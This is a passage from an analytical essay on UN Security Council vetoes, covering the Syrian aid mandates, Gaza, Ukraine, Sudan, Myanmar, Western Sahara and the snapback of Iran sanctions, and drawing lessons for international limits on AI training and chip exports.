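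In return, Assad got the power to stop the convoys by withdrawing his permission, a power the Council had denied him for nine years. Aid workers also worried about what his government might learn. Refugees International's *UN Crossborder Aid to Syria Requires More Than Consent* warned that data shared with the government could endanger staff and recipients, and that the change might end a $150 million fund for local Syrian organisations. Assad did not close the crossings, and his government kept renewing its permission until it fell.

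### After Assad

In December 2024, rebels led by HTS, the group that had been receiving the convoys on the Syrian side of Bab al-Hawa, took Damascus. HTS now led the government whose consent the UN needed, and it let the aid continue. As ordinary trade across the border recovered, the UN shifted to commercial supply routes, and it formally ended the operation in May 2026.

UN News' *UN winds down Türkiye-Syria aid route, after more than 65,000 lifesaving journeys* reports 58,955 trucks "between August 2014 and the route closure" and a further 6,124 that crossed under agreements with the Syrian authorities. "Route closure" almost certainly means July 2023 rather than 2026, because the Council's authorisation ended then and every later truck needed Syrian consent. The 6,124 trucks probably crossed between February 2023, when Assad first opened the two smaller crossings, and May 2026. The 58,955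 figure may leave out the 4,704 trucks that came from Jordan and Iraq, since the UN was describing its route from Türkiye.

On these dates the UN sent about 550 trucks a month under the Council's authority and fewer than 160 a month with Syria's consent. The change to consent is only part of the explanation for the fall, because donors were also giving less and, after 2024, shops and traders could supply much of what the trucks had carried.

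The UN also says that the operation helped an average of 1.25 million people a year, but does not explain how it calculated this. In March 2020 alone, cross-border food aid reached 1.8 million people, and in July 2023 the American ambassador said that 2.7 million were receiving help every month. The average is plausible only if the operation reached far fewer people in its early and late years.

### Why it lasted nine years

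Aid could cross without Assad's consent mainly because his forces did not hold the crossings. Where they did, as at Al-Ramtha after 2018, the operation stopped, and convoys that had to pass his soldiers needed his permission. The Council's authority resolved the UN's legal doubts, but rebels and Turkish-backed forces had already removed the physical obstacle.

Türkiye did most of the remaining work. Its customs officers checked the cargo and scanned returning lorries for anything dangerous. In 2020 it opened the crossings seven days a week, which helped the UN send a record 1,486 trucks in March. Türkiye already housed millions of Syrian refugees, so it had good reason to keep the people of Idlib fed on their side of the border. A less willing neighbour could have ended the operation without a Security Council vote.

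Russia could have ended the cross-border aid mandate in any year from 2014, but for a long time chose only to shrink it. Security Council Report thought that keeping the Bab al-Hawa crossing open seemed to suit both Russia and Syria. The aid went to an area that Damascus did not govern, Western donors paid for it, and cutting it off risked sending more refugees into Türkiye, with which Russia had negotiated a ceasefire in Idlib. The renewals also gave Moscow regular opportunities to ask for concessions, and the later texts did include more on early recovery and cross-line aid. TIMEP's *The New Cross-Border Predicament in Syria* (2023) says the vetoes began when Russia stopped getting political concessions for its ally.

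This kind of cooperation would be harder to get on AI. Assad lost little when food reached people he did not rule, but a state ordered to cap its training runs would give up something it valued, and its protector on the Security Council might value it too.

### How expiry dates favoured Russia

Because the mandate expired, the sponsors had to find nine votes at every renewal and persuade Russia not to use its veto. If the Council had authorised the crossings indefinitely, Russia would have had to win a vote to close one. It could not have found the nine votes needed, since its own drafts got four in July 2020 and two in July 2023, and it would have faced the same reverse veto as over Libya.

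As each deadline approached, the sponsors were left to choose between what Russia would accept and nothing. Most of them thought one crossing much better than none, and Russia knew it. Russia also preferred one crossing to none for most of this period, but it had less to lose by misjudging how far the sponsors would go, because the people who would go hungry were neither its responsibility nor its voters.

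Concessions were also hard to reverse. The sponsors started each new draft from the last text, and no crossing returned to the Council's list once removed, although members tried to restore Al Yarubiyah in 2020 and to reopen other crossings in 2021 and 2023. Shorter terms made this worse by giving Russia two chances a year to ask for more concessions. The Secretary-General repeatedly asked for twelve-month terms, because agencies had to plan projects and spend money well before a deadline without knowing whether they would be able to deliver aid.

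Russia and China had a fair case for expiry dates, even if the dates were also a tactic. They had agreed to an exceptional measure during an emergency, and expiry dates let them review it as the war changed and the government recovered territory. They would probably not have voted for an open-ended authorisation in 2014, so the choice then may have been between a temporary mandate and none. The temporary mandate was worth accepting because it allowed nine years of aid to millions of people.

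The same bargain would work less well for a cap on AI training. Food that reached Idlib in 2019 had already fed people by the time Russia closed a crossing in 2020. If a cap lapsed after two years, the unwilling state could start the training run it had postponed, perhaps with better chips. The cap's sponsors would do better with a procedure like the snapback in the 2015 Iran deal, under which lifted sanctions returned unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

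## Gaza, Ukraine, Sudan and Myanmar: unequal enforcement and attempts to limit the veto

The most common complaint about R2P, that the Security Council enforces it selectively, comes from comparisons like the one between Libya and Sudan. The Council authorised force in Libya in March 2011 with ten votes in favour, but when fourteen members voted in November 2024 for a draft calling on Sudan's warring armies to stop fighting, Russia vetoed it.

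In 2005 governments promised only to act "on a case-by-case basis", so they accepted some unevenness. Critics make the more specific charge that the Council treats similar cases differently according to the interests of its five permanent members. If they are right, a population's chance of protection depends less on what its attackers do than on whether a permanent member will use its veto to shield the attackers. Syria fits this charge well, and the next four crises involve other attackers and other protectors.

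### Twelve vetoed drafts

The table lists drafts on the four crises that failed because of a veto between 2007 and the end of 2025. It leaves out amendments, the Palestinian application for UN membership, and two American drafts on Gaza that Russia and China vetoed.

| Crisis | Date | What the draft would have done | For–against–abstaining | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 12 January 2007 | Called for an end to attacks on minorities and the release of political prisoners | 9–3–3 | China, Russia |
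| Ukraine | 15 March 2014 | Declared Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| Ukraine | 29 July 2015 | Set up a court to try those who shot down a Malaysian airliner | 11–1–3 | Russia |
| Ukraine | 25 February 2022 | Demanded that Russia withdraw its troops | 11–1–3 | Russia |
| Ukraine | 30 September 2022 | Rejected Russia's annexation of four regions | 10–1–4 | Russia |
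| Gaza | 18 October 2023 | Called for pauses in the fighting to let in aid | 12–1–2 | US |
| Gaza | 8 December 2023 | Demanded a ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US |
| Gaza | 20 February 2024 | Demanded a ceasefire | 13–1–1 | US |
| Sudan | 18 November 2024 | Called for an end to hostilities and for access for aid | 14–1–0 | Russia |
| Gaza | 20 November 2024 | Demanded a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US |
| Gaza | 4 June 2025 | Demanded a ceasefire | 14–1–0 | US |
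| Gaza | 18 September 2025 | Demanded a ceasefire and an end to limits on aid | 14–1–0 | US |

The war in Gaza began when Hamas, the Islamist group that ran the territory, attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and killed about 1,200 people. By the end of 2025 Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 Palestinian deaths. Two days before the last American veto, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Israel was committing genocide, which Israel denies. According to the UN, the American representative, Morgan Ortagus, said her country's opposition would surprise nobody because the draft resolution did not condemn Hamas or recognise Israel's right to defend itself. The draft did omit both, but it demanded that Hamas release all its hostages and threatened Israel with no penalty.

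The Council did pass some resolutions on Gaza. Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys* lists four, all of which passed because the United States, Russia or both abstained. In November 2025, after President Donald Trump had brokered a ceasefire, the Council adopted an American text that endorsed his peace plan and authorised an international force in Gaza to work with Israel. Russia and China abstained. The Council could act once the United States, Israel's protector, wanted it to and had written the terms. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations still counted Gaza among the wars that had paralysed the Security Council.

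Russia, the attacker in Ukraine, has its own veto in the Security Council. On 25 February 2022, the day after the full invasion began, the Council voted on a draft resolution about the invasion. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII and changed "condemns" to "deplores", which persuaded China to abstain, but Russia still vetoed the draft. Three years later the Trump administration proposed a short resolution that called for a swift end to the war and blamed nobody. Russia vetoed two European amendments that would have made it more favourable to Ukraine, then voted for the unamended text, while Britain and France abstained.

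That resolution did not stop the war. The UN's monitors confirmed 2,222 civilians killed and 13,058 injured between January and August 2026, 55 per cent more casualties than in the same months of 2025, according to *ООН і обов’язок захищати* ("The UN and the duty to protect") by Matteo Mecacci, who directs a policy institute in Kyiv. Mecacci argues that R2P is still useful there because governments that send Ukraine air defences are helping a state that is trying to protect its people. This help falls under the second pillar of R2P, which requires Ukraine's consent but no vote in the Council.

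Sudan's army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that was once its partner. According to *The Judge Who Armed the War* (Bhattacharjee, 2026), eleven million people are displaced and nearly twenty-one million face severe hunger. Russia said it vetoed the draft resolution because the text bypassed Sudan's sovereign government. Russia also had interests in the outcome of the war. The American government had accused Wagner, a Russian mercenary company, of supplying the RSF with missiles, and Russia wanted a naval base on the part of the coast that the army held.

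A resolution might not have achieved much. In June 2024, with Russia abstaining, the Council demanded that the RSF lift its siege of El Fasher, a city in Darfur. The RSF took the city in October 2025 and killed thousands of people there. In January 2024, the Council's panel of experts, which reports on breaches of its sanctions, had already said there were credible reports that the United Arab Emirates was arming the RSF. The UAE, a wealthy partner of several permanent members, denies this. The Council has not penalised it, and no permanent member has had to use a veto to protect it.

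Myanmar also shows that counting vetoes can miss much of the obstruction in the Council. After their joint veto in 2007, China and Russia resisted Council action mostly during negotiations. When the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh in 2017, China opposed a resolution and the Council settled for a statement. The army seized power in February 2021, and the Council took until December 2022 to pass a resolution demanding an end to the violence. Twelve members voted for it, and China, India and Russia abstained. It contained no arms embargo. Tom Andrews, the UN's expert on human rights in Myanmar, reported in 2023 that the military had imported at least a billion dollars' worth of arms and materials since the coup, about two-thirds of it from Russia and China. In 2026, Security Council Report's *Security Council Working Methods* still listed Myanmar among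 the situations where divisions between the permanent members prevented meaningful engagement.

### Which crises led to strong action

Four cases can be picked to suit an argument, whereas *Paths to intervention* (Binder, 2015) compares all 31 major humanitarian crises between 1991 and 2004 that met a common standard of severity. It uses Kosovo as the minimum, requiring at least two consecutive years of armed conflict, including one of major conflict, together with displacement, hunger or disease.

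Binder ranked the UN's responses from no action, through humanitarian aid, observers and traditional peacekeeping, to sanctions, peacekeeping with powers to use force, and military intervention. Binder counted sanctions and everything above them as strong because they did not need the target's consent. Only 13 of the 31 crises got a strong response.

He then tested five possible explanations: the scale of the suffering, its effects on neighbouring countries, media attention, how deeply international institutions were already involved, and the target's ability to resist. He used fuzzy-set analysis, scoring each case between 0 and 1 on every condition and looking for combinations that reliably go with the outcome. An ordinary statistical test instead estimates the average effect of each factor separately.

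No single condition was enough to produce strong action. It followed when suffering was great and institutions were already heavily involved, provided that the crisis also either spilled over into neighbouring countries or took place in a state with a weak army and no powerful allies. These two combinations account for 11 of the 13 strong responses. The exceptions are Kosovo, where suffering was comparatively limited, and Angola in the early 1990s, where the UN had only a small observer mission beforehand. Media attention had no consistent effect on whether strong action followed.

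Weak responses typically involved targets that were able to resist. That strength explained the weak response only when combined with little previous involvement by international institutions, or with both limited suffering and limited effects on neighbouring countries. These two combinations covered 14 of the 18 cases, including Myanmar, Darfur and Chechnya, where Russia was fighting separatists. Strength did not always prevent intervention. Iraq had the highest possible score for resistance in 1991, yet Binder counts a military intervention in the north of the country.

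The findings support the first half of the selectivity charge, because the Council did treat comparable suffering differently, and in a regular pattern. They are less useful for the second half, because Binder deliberately did not test whether the permanent members' interests explain the results. Strong action requires their agreement by definition, so that explanation would be nearly circular. The score for ability to resist also combines the size of the target state's army with whether the state has a powerful ally. The study therefore cannot separate cases where the Council held back out of prudence, because a war would be too destructive, from the cases critics object to, where it held back because a member was shielding an ally.

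Binder says the method finds patterns but does not show the mechanism behind them, which would take detailed study of each case. Previous involvement is also an awkward explanation, since the same governments decided earlier whether to get involved. The period studied is another limitation, because it ends before the 2005 summit and covers years when vetoes were rare. Libya would not have qualified for the comparison, because its war was a month old when the Council authorised force.

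If the pattern still holds, it is discouraging for early action on AI. Both combinations include great suffering, so neither would cover a dangerous AI project that has not yet hurt anyone. Most states also have no international inspectors in their data centres whose work the Council might want to protect.

### Is some protection better than none?

The usual reply to the charge of selectivity, given by the Canadian-backed commission in 2001, is that being unable to help everyone is no reason to help nobody. For example, UN peacekeepers with a mandate to use force, supported by British troops, helped end Sierra Leone's civil war in 2002, while the Council took no such action in Chechnya. Abandoning Sierra Leone for the sake of consistency would not have helped anyone in Chechnya. Mecacci makes the same point about Ukraine. Inconsistent responses in Gaza, Sudan and Myanmar are a reason for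 more consistency rather than for protecting fewer people.

A second reply is that inaction is sometimes wise. Binder (2017), in *Why Does UN Humanitarian Intervention Remain Selective?*, cites Adam Roberts and Dominik Zaum for the view that selectivity can keep the UN out of ill-conceived operations. Pushkina et al. (2021) compared 32 military peacekeeping missions and found that success depended most consistently on whether the parties inside the country consented and cooperated. In October 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that the conditions for a successful protection force in Sudan did not exist. Nobody has seriously proposed that the UN fight Russia over Ukraine.

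But this argument justifies only refusals to authorise force, and none of the twelve drafts in the table would have authorised it. Russia's veto of a call for a ceasefire in Sudan is hard to explain as caution about using force, and so are the American vetoes on Gaza.

Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America also object that rules enforced only against weak states lose their authority. Three days before the invasion of Ukraine, Kenya's ambassador, Martin Kimani, defended Ukraine's borders in the Council and in the same speech condemned powerful states, including Council members, for breaching international law with little regard. Kenya objected to exemptions for the powerful but still supported the rule, and it voted for the February 2022 draft.

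The case of Sudan's former president, Omar al-Bashir, shows how this resentment can weaken enforcement. In 2005 the Council referred Darfur to the International Criminal Court. At American insistence, it exempted people serving in operations there who came from other states that had not joined the court. The court ordered Bashir's arrest in 2009. The African Union asked the Council to suspend the case and, when it got no answer it could accept, told its members that July not to cooperate with the arrest. Bashir later visited several countries that belonged to the court, including Kenya in 2010 and South Africa in 2015. Some of his hosts were protecting a fellow ruler, but the Council's record gave them a respectable reason for not arresting him. The Council did nothing to punish them.

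The commission's reply does not answer this objection, because it considers each rescue separately. The Council's behavior in other cases affects how willing governments are to carry out its orders. An embargo on AI chips would be especially vulnerable to unwilling governments. Chips are small and valuable, and a country that thought the embargo was a way for the leading AI powers to keep their lead could let traders re-export them with little risk of being caught.

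### Promises not to use the veto

Since 2005, the African Union has held that the veto should be abolished, and that new permanent members should have it for as long as it exists. Neither change is likely soon, because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Most efforts have therefore tried to persuade the five to use the veto less. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) surveys the options that don't require amending the Charter.

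France proposed in 2013 that the permanent members agree to suspend the veto in cases of mass atrocity. Under the original plan, the Secretary-General would decide whether a case qualified, at the request of at least fifty states. France also wanted an exception for cases involving a permanent member's vital interests, which would probably have covered Russia's vetoes on Ukraine. In 2015 France and Mexico turned the idea into a declaration, which more than a hundred states now support. The declaration is voluntary and contains no procedure for deciding when it applies.

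The code of conduct, which a group of smaller states led by Liechtenstein drew up the same year, is broader. Its signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft for timely action against genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes, and the promise applies to elected members too. More than 120 states have signed, including Britain and France but not China, Russia or the United States.

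Britain and France had already stopped using the veto, so the code has constrained them little. It also leaves room for votes that seem to break it. In October 2023 both voted against a Russian draft that called for a humanitarian ceasefire in Gaza, mainly because it did not condemn Hamas. Only five members voted for the draft, so these votes were not vetoes, but the code covers any vote against a credible draft. Britain and France could say that this one was not credible, and no one is responsible for deciding whether it was. If the United States signed the code, it could say the same about most of the drafts in the table. Neither promise covers a danger from AI unless the danger takes the form of one of the listed crimes.

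The veto initiative of April 2022, another Liechtenstein project, requires the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto and invites the state that cast it to explain (Resolution 76/262). This procedure led to the Council's special report on the July 2023 votes that ended its Syrian aid mandate. Moutawakil (2026), in *L’Assemblée générale de l’ONU se penche sur le veto russe*, counts fifteen uses by November 2026, on subjects from Mali to weapons in space. The initiative does not try to restrain the vote itself, and the debate cannot reverse a veto or lead automatically to a resolution. The debate is meant to make a veto more politically damaging, and so to discourage the next one.

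The General Assembly's debates on vetoes have not obviously reduced their use. According to Security Council Report, vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and four in 2025. In April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that eleven members supported, by the UN's count, and another veto that year blocked a draft about experts on sanctions against Iran. There might have been more vetoes without the debates, but permanent members seem able to tolerate the embarrassment. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) told the Assembly in June that the way members often use the veto continued to raise serious concerns.

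To limit the veto, Bhattacharjee would start with the UN Charter's existing requirement that a party to a dispute abstain from decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Bhattacharjee places the Sudan draft under that chapter because it only urged and recommended measures, and argues that involvement in the war made Russia a party to the dispute. Russia's complaint that the draft ignored Sudan's government supports the Chapter VI classification, because the government's consent would not matter under Chapter VII. Norway similarly said in February 2022 that Russia should have abstained from the vote on its invasion of Ukraine.

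The argument is good, and the Sudan draft would have passed by fourteen votes to none if members had enforced the rule. But the Council has largely stopped applying it and has no agreed way to decide who is a party.

### What the General Assembly can do after a veto

The Assembly created the Uniting for Peace procedure in 1950 to get round Soviet vetoes. It allows a matter blocked in the Council to go to an emergency special session of the Assembly. Nine Council members or a majority of the Assembly can call a session, and the Council's vote is procedural, so no veto applies. Two days after Russia blocked the Ukraine draft in February 2022, the Council called a session over Russia's objection. On 2 March the Assembly demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. In December 2023, after an American veto, it demanded a ceasefire in Gaza by 153 votes to 10, but the fighting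 continued there, as it had in Ukraine.

Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, asked whether the Uniting for Peace procedure still serves any purpose, since the Charter itself lets the General Assembly respond to a veto by discussing threats to peace and making recommendations. *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse, 2026) examined 46 responses since 1950. Only 18 involved an emergency session under the procedure, and 34 followed an actual or presumed veto.

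The General Assembly's most common response was to call for an end to fighting, and its least common was to recommend enforcement. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that the Assembly must refer any coercive action to the Security Council. The Assembly has still taken some practical steps. In 2016, after years of Russian vetoes, it set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. In 2021 it recommended that states stop arms from reaching Myanmar, though the two biggest suppliers ignored this.

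A precedent from the Korean War looks more useful for AI. In 1951 the Assembly asked all states to stop sending arms, petroleum and strategic transport goods to China and North Korea, and created a committee to monitor the embargo. Gaston and colleagues call this arguably the first sanctions regime, and compare the committee to the Council's later panels of experts. The Assembly could likewise recommend that states withhold advanced chips from a country that refused AI limits, and appoint people to report on who complied. Governments can refuse to export chips without the Council's permission. A large vote in the Assembly would make it easier for a reluctant exporter to explain that decision at home, and harder for the target to describe it as an American or Chinese plot. But the vote would not be binding, so an exporter could keep selling chips for the revenue.

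### The end of the Western Sahara mission

On 30 October 2026 a veto ended a UN mission that had lasted 35 years. The Council sent it to Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony in north-west Africa, in 1991 to monitor a ceasefire between Morocco, which controls most of the territory, and the Polisario Front, which wants independence. The mission was also meant to organise a referendum, which never took place because the two sides could not agree on who could vote. By June 2026 it had 359 civilian and military staff, according to allAfrica's *Western Sahara* (2026).

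Disagreement about Western Sahara's future was behind the dispute over the mission's survival. In October 2025 the Council had renewed the mission for a year and adopted Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan rule as the basis for talks, with Russia abstaining. A year later the United States proposed a draft that went much further, according to *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026). It described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as "the only feasible solution" and would have closed the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027, replacing it with a political mission that would not prepare a referendum.

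Eleven members voted for the American draft, but Russia vetoed it, saying that it prejudged the outcome of the talks. Russia then proposed a plain one-year renewal, which received three votes in favor and one against, with eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The United States cast the vote against but did not need its veto, because most of the members that had backed its own draft abstained. The mandate expired the next day.

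Russia's veto closed the mission, but the mission would also have closed if the abstaining members had voted for the Russian draft, because the American vote against it would then have counted as a veto. During the Syrian renewals, Western governments had accepted Moscow's terms because they thought one border crossing was better than none. This time the United States voted against continuing the mission unchanged, although the alternative was no mission. Morocco's royal palace said afterwards that the conflict should no longer be on the Council's agenda.

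The Assembly debated the veto on 10 and 11 November. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* urges it to go further and preserve the mission's most useful functions, monitoring the ceasefire line, where fighting resumed in 2020, and keeping contact between the two sides. Gaston's earlier article for United Nations University, *Could the General Assembly authorize peacekeepers to address ongoing crises?*, describes precedents. In 1956 the Assembly created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, for the Suez crisis. In 1958 and 1961 it enlarged the tasks of missions that the Council had already sent to Lebanon and the Congo, and the Council later accepted the changes. In the 1990s it set up a small office to take over the work of a lapsed Council mission in Afghanistan.

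The Assembly could follow any of these examples in Western Sahara, and it controls the UN's budget. But it cannot station people anywhere without the consent of the government concerned, which in practice means Morocco. Morocco has the support of the United States, Britain and France and now sees little reason for the UN to be involved. A small office for contacts and reporting seems the most that it might accept.

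An AI inspectorate that needed the Council to renew its mandate every year could end the same way, even if every state still wanted inspections. One permanent member might use the renewal to demand a ruling on who may build the most capable systems, another might refuse, and the inspections would stop. The OPCW survived the vetoes over Syria because it has its own treaty and members, none of whom has a veto.

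### Russia's defence, and hopes for a multipolar Council

A few days before the Western Sahara vote, Anna Evstigneeva, Russia's deputy ambassador, defended the veto in the Assembly. RAPSI's *Вето в СБ выступает механизмом учета позиций сторон* (2026), a Russian news report, summarises the speech. She said critics wrongly assume that the Council works when it adopts a resolution and fails when someone blocks one, because a bad resolution can make a conflict worse, and she gave Libya as an example. She accused some governments of putting forward drafts they knew would fail so they could blame whoever vetoed them. She argued that limiting the veto would move disagreements between permanent members from the Council to the battlefield rather than remove them.

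This defence of the veto is partly right. The veto exists to keep the UN from going to war with one of its strongest members, the Libyan campaign did go beyond what several members thought they had allowed, and sponsors sometimes prefer a veto to a compromise. But the defence is much weaker for the drafts Russia has vetoed in these crises. The Sudan draft could not have started a war between great powers, and the disagreement over Ukraine had already become a war when Russia voted. Evstigneeva also asked the Assembly not to encroach on the Council's powers, which would leave states nowhere else to take a matter after a veto.

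Manulak (2026) is more hopeful, suggesting in *The United Nations Was Built for a Multipolar World* that the spread of power among more states may help the UN overcome obstacles that have always hindered its work on collective security. When the permanent members are not divided into two fixed camps, a government may find partners on one issue among its opponents on another. Some recent votes fit this argument. The United States and Russia voted together on Ukraine in 2025 while Britain and France abstained, and Russia and China let the American plan for Gaza pass.

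However, both texts suited the power most able to block them. The first did not blame Russia, and the United States wrote the second. Looser alliances may produce more resolutions of this kind without making it easier to act against a permanent member or a state it is determined to protect. The spread of power has not changed who holds a veto either. India, Brazil and all African states still lack permanent seats, so the states most likely to complain about unequal enforcement have little say in changing it.

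## Nuclear programmes in Iran and North Korea, 2006–2026

The Security Council tried to stop the governments of Iran and North Korea from acquiring a technology. This is much closer to what an order on AI would have to do than the Council's task in Libya and Syria, where it had to decide whether to protect people from their own government.

The dispute with Iran has mostly been about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapons need about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both, so a government seeking a bomb can claim that it is making fuel for power stations. Inspectors can measure the level of enrichment, as they could measure computing power under a compute threshold. The case against Iran has always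 rested on what might happen later, like the case against an AI system that has not yet harmed anyone.

Russia and China were reluctant to judge how other rulers treated their people, but they had a selfish reason to oppose new nuclear powers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, only the five permanent members may have nuclear weapons. Every other state that joins promises not to build them and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

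The UN Security Council declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatened the peace, and it repeated this in later texts, such as the preamble to *UN Resolution 2270 (2016)*, on North Korea. It therefore did not have to argue the point each time. Governments would have to persuade the Council that AI threatens the peace before it could order any safety measures.

### Sanctions on Iran, 2006–2010

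Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, so it had consented to inspection long before the dispute began. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed two nuclear sites that Iran had not declared, and inspectors then uncovered many years of secret work. In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, and China and Russia voted in favour.

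The UN Security Council first asked Iran to suspend enrichment in a non-binding statement in March 2006. Six resolutions followed. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* sets out their terms and votes.

| Resolution | Date | For–against–abstaining | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 | 31 July 2006 | 14–1–0 | An order to suspend enrichment, without sanctions |
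| 1737 | 23 December 2006 | 15–0–0 | A ban on supplying listed nuclear and missile goods, and asset freezes |
| 1747 | 24 March 2007 | 15–0–0 | A ban on Iranian arms exports, and 28 more names on the asset freeze |
| 1803 | 3 March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Travel bans, and a call to inspect suspicious cargo |
| 1835 | 27 September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Nothing new |
| 1929 | 9 June 2010 | 12–2–1 | A ban on selling Iran heavy weapons, and a panel of experts |

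Only elected members dissented. Qatar voted against the first resolution and Indonesia abstained on the fourth. Brazil and Turkey, which had just negotiated their own deal with Tehran, voted against the last one, and Lebanon abstained. The permanent members' agreement had some practical effect, since Russia cancelled a large sale of air-defence missiles to Iran after the 2010 vote.

In return for their agreement, China and Russia kept the UN measures away from Iran's oil exports, which funded most of the government's spending. The heaviest pressure came in 2012, when the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. The UN resolutions made those steps easier to defend but did not require them.

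Iran kept enriching uranium while under sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, credits the sanctions with slowing the programme, though Iran was still improving its ability to make material for a bomb.

### How snapback reversed the veto

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, Germany and the European Union. Iran would give up about two-thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, enrich to no more than 3.67 per cent, and accept closer inspection. In return the UN, the European Union and the United States would lift nuclear-related sanctions. After nine years of ordering Iran to stop enriching, the Council settled for a cap. A state that refused to stop training large AI models might similarly be persuaded to accept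 a limit, provided it wanted something other governments were withholding.

The veto made it hard to lift the UN sanctions on Iran. If the Security Council repealed them and Iran then cheated, Russia or China could block their return. If the Council suspended them for a year at a time, the United States could end the relief by vetoing a renewal, whatever Iran had done. The negotiators needed a way to restore the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent.

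Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, set out how UN sanctions on Iran could be restored. The United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015) contains the text. Under paragraph 11, any state in the nuclear deal may notify the Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". The Council then has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes such a draft within ten days, the Council's president must. Under paragraph 12, if the Council does not adopt the draft, all the old sanctions return at the end of the thirtieth day.

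If Britain complains and Russia thinks the complaint is unfounded, Russia can vote for the draft resolution to continue sanctions relief and persuade every other member except Britain to do the same. Britain can still veto the draft, and the sanctions then return. Russia's own veto is useless here because vetoing the draft would also end the relief.

The drafters used the same approach for Iran's purchases of nuclear equipment. A commission made up of the states in the deal would review each proposed sale, and its recommendation would take effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days.

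Russia and China got several limits in return. The whole arrangement would end after ten years, on 18 October 2025, and the Council would then drop Iran's nuclear programme from its agenda. Returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had signed in good faith. Paragraph 27 says that nothing in the deal sets a precedent for any other state. Opponents of snapback for AI would cite that paragraph, although it could not stop the Council from using the idea again if the permanent members agreed.

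Snapback also let a state restore either all sanctions or none, which made it poorly suited to small breaches. Iran had announced in advance that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying with the deal.

The deal worked for a while. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps the deal required, and the UN sanctions ended. Iran then kept largely within the main limits until mid-2019.

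### The American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had not found that Iran was breaking it. Foreign companies left Iran to protect their American business, and the European governments could not make up the loss. From July 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits one after another. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to sites and information. It was soon enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

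The snapback of UN sanctions could punish Iran for cheating, but it gave Iran no remedy when the United States left the nuclear deal. No procedure could restore Iran's oil sales or bring back the foreign companies that had withdrawn. An AI agreement would probably have the same imbalance, because other governments can cut off a small state's supply of chips, but the small state has no comparable way to punish a great power that breaks the agreement.

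In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to use snapback. The other members of the Council replied that a state that had left the deal could not invoke it. Crisis Group quotes the European Union's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, making the same objection. The United States had a textual argument, since paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231 still listed it by name among the participants. Washington announced in September that the sanctions were back. But the Council's president had declined to start the process, and Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that he could not act while the matter was uncertain. Almost every government ignored the announcement, and the Biden administration dropped the claim in February 2021.

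The procedure was supposed to be automatic, and yet it had no effect once nearly everyone refused to recognise its use.

### Snapback in 2025

Britain, France and Germany had better standing because they had never left the deal. On 28 August 2025 they notified the Council that Iran was in significant breach. In their letter, summarised in Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), they said that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over forty times the agreed limit, and that inspectors could no longer account for several hundred kilograms enriched to 60 per cent. Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June, and the Iranian parliament had then suspended cooperation with the IAEA.

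The three governments had offered to postpone the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran reached an understanding with the IAEA in September, but it set no dates. The Europeans also faced a deadline, because the power to restore sanctions would lapse on 18 October, and Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month.

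On 19 September the Council voted on the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, so the Western members did not need their vetoes. A week later a Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal by six months also failed by four votes to nine, according to Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025). The sanctions returned on 27 September. The Secretary-General had not acted in 2020, but this time his office confirmed that the sanctions were in force, as AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025) reports.

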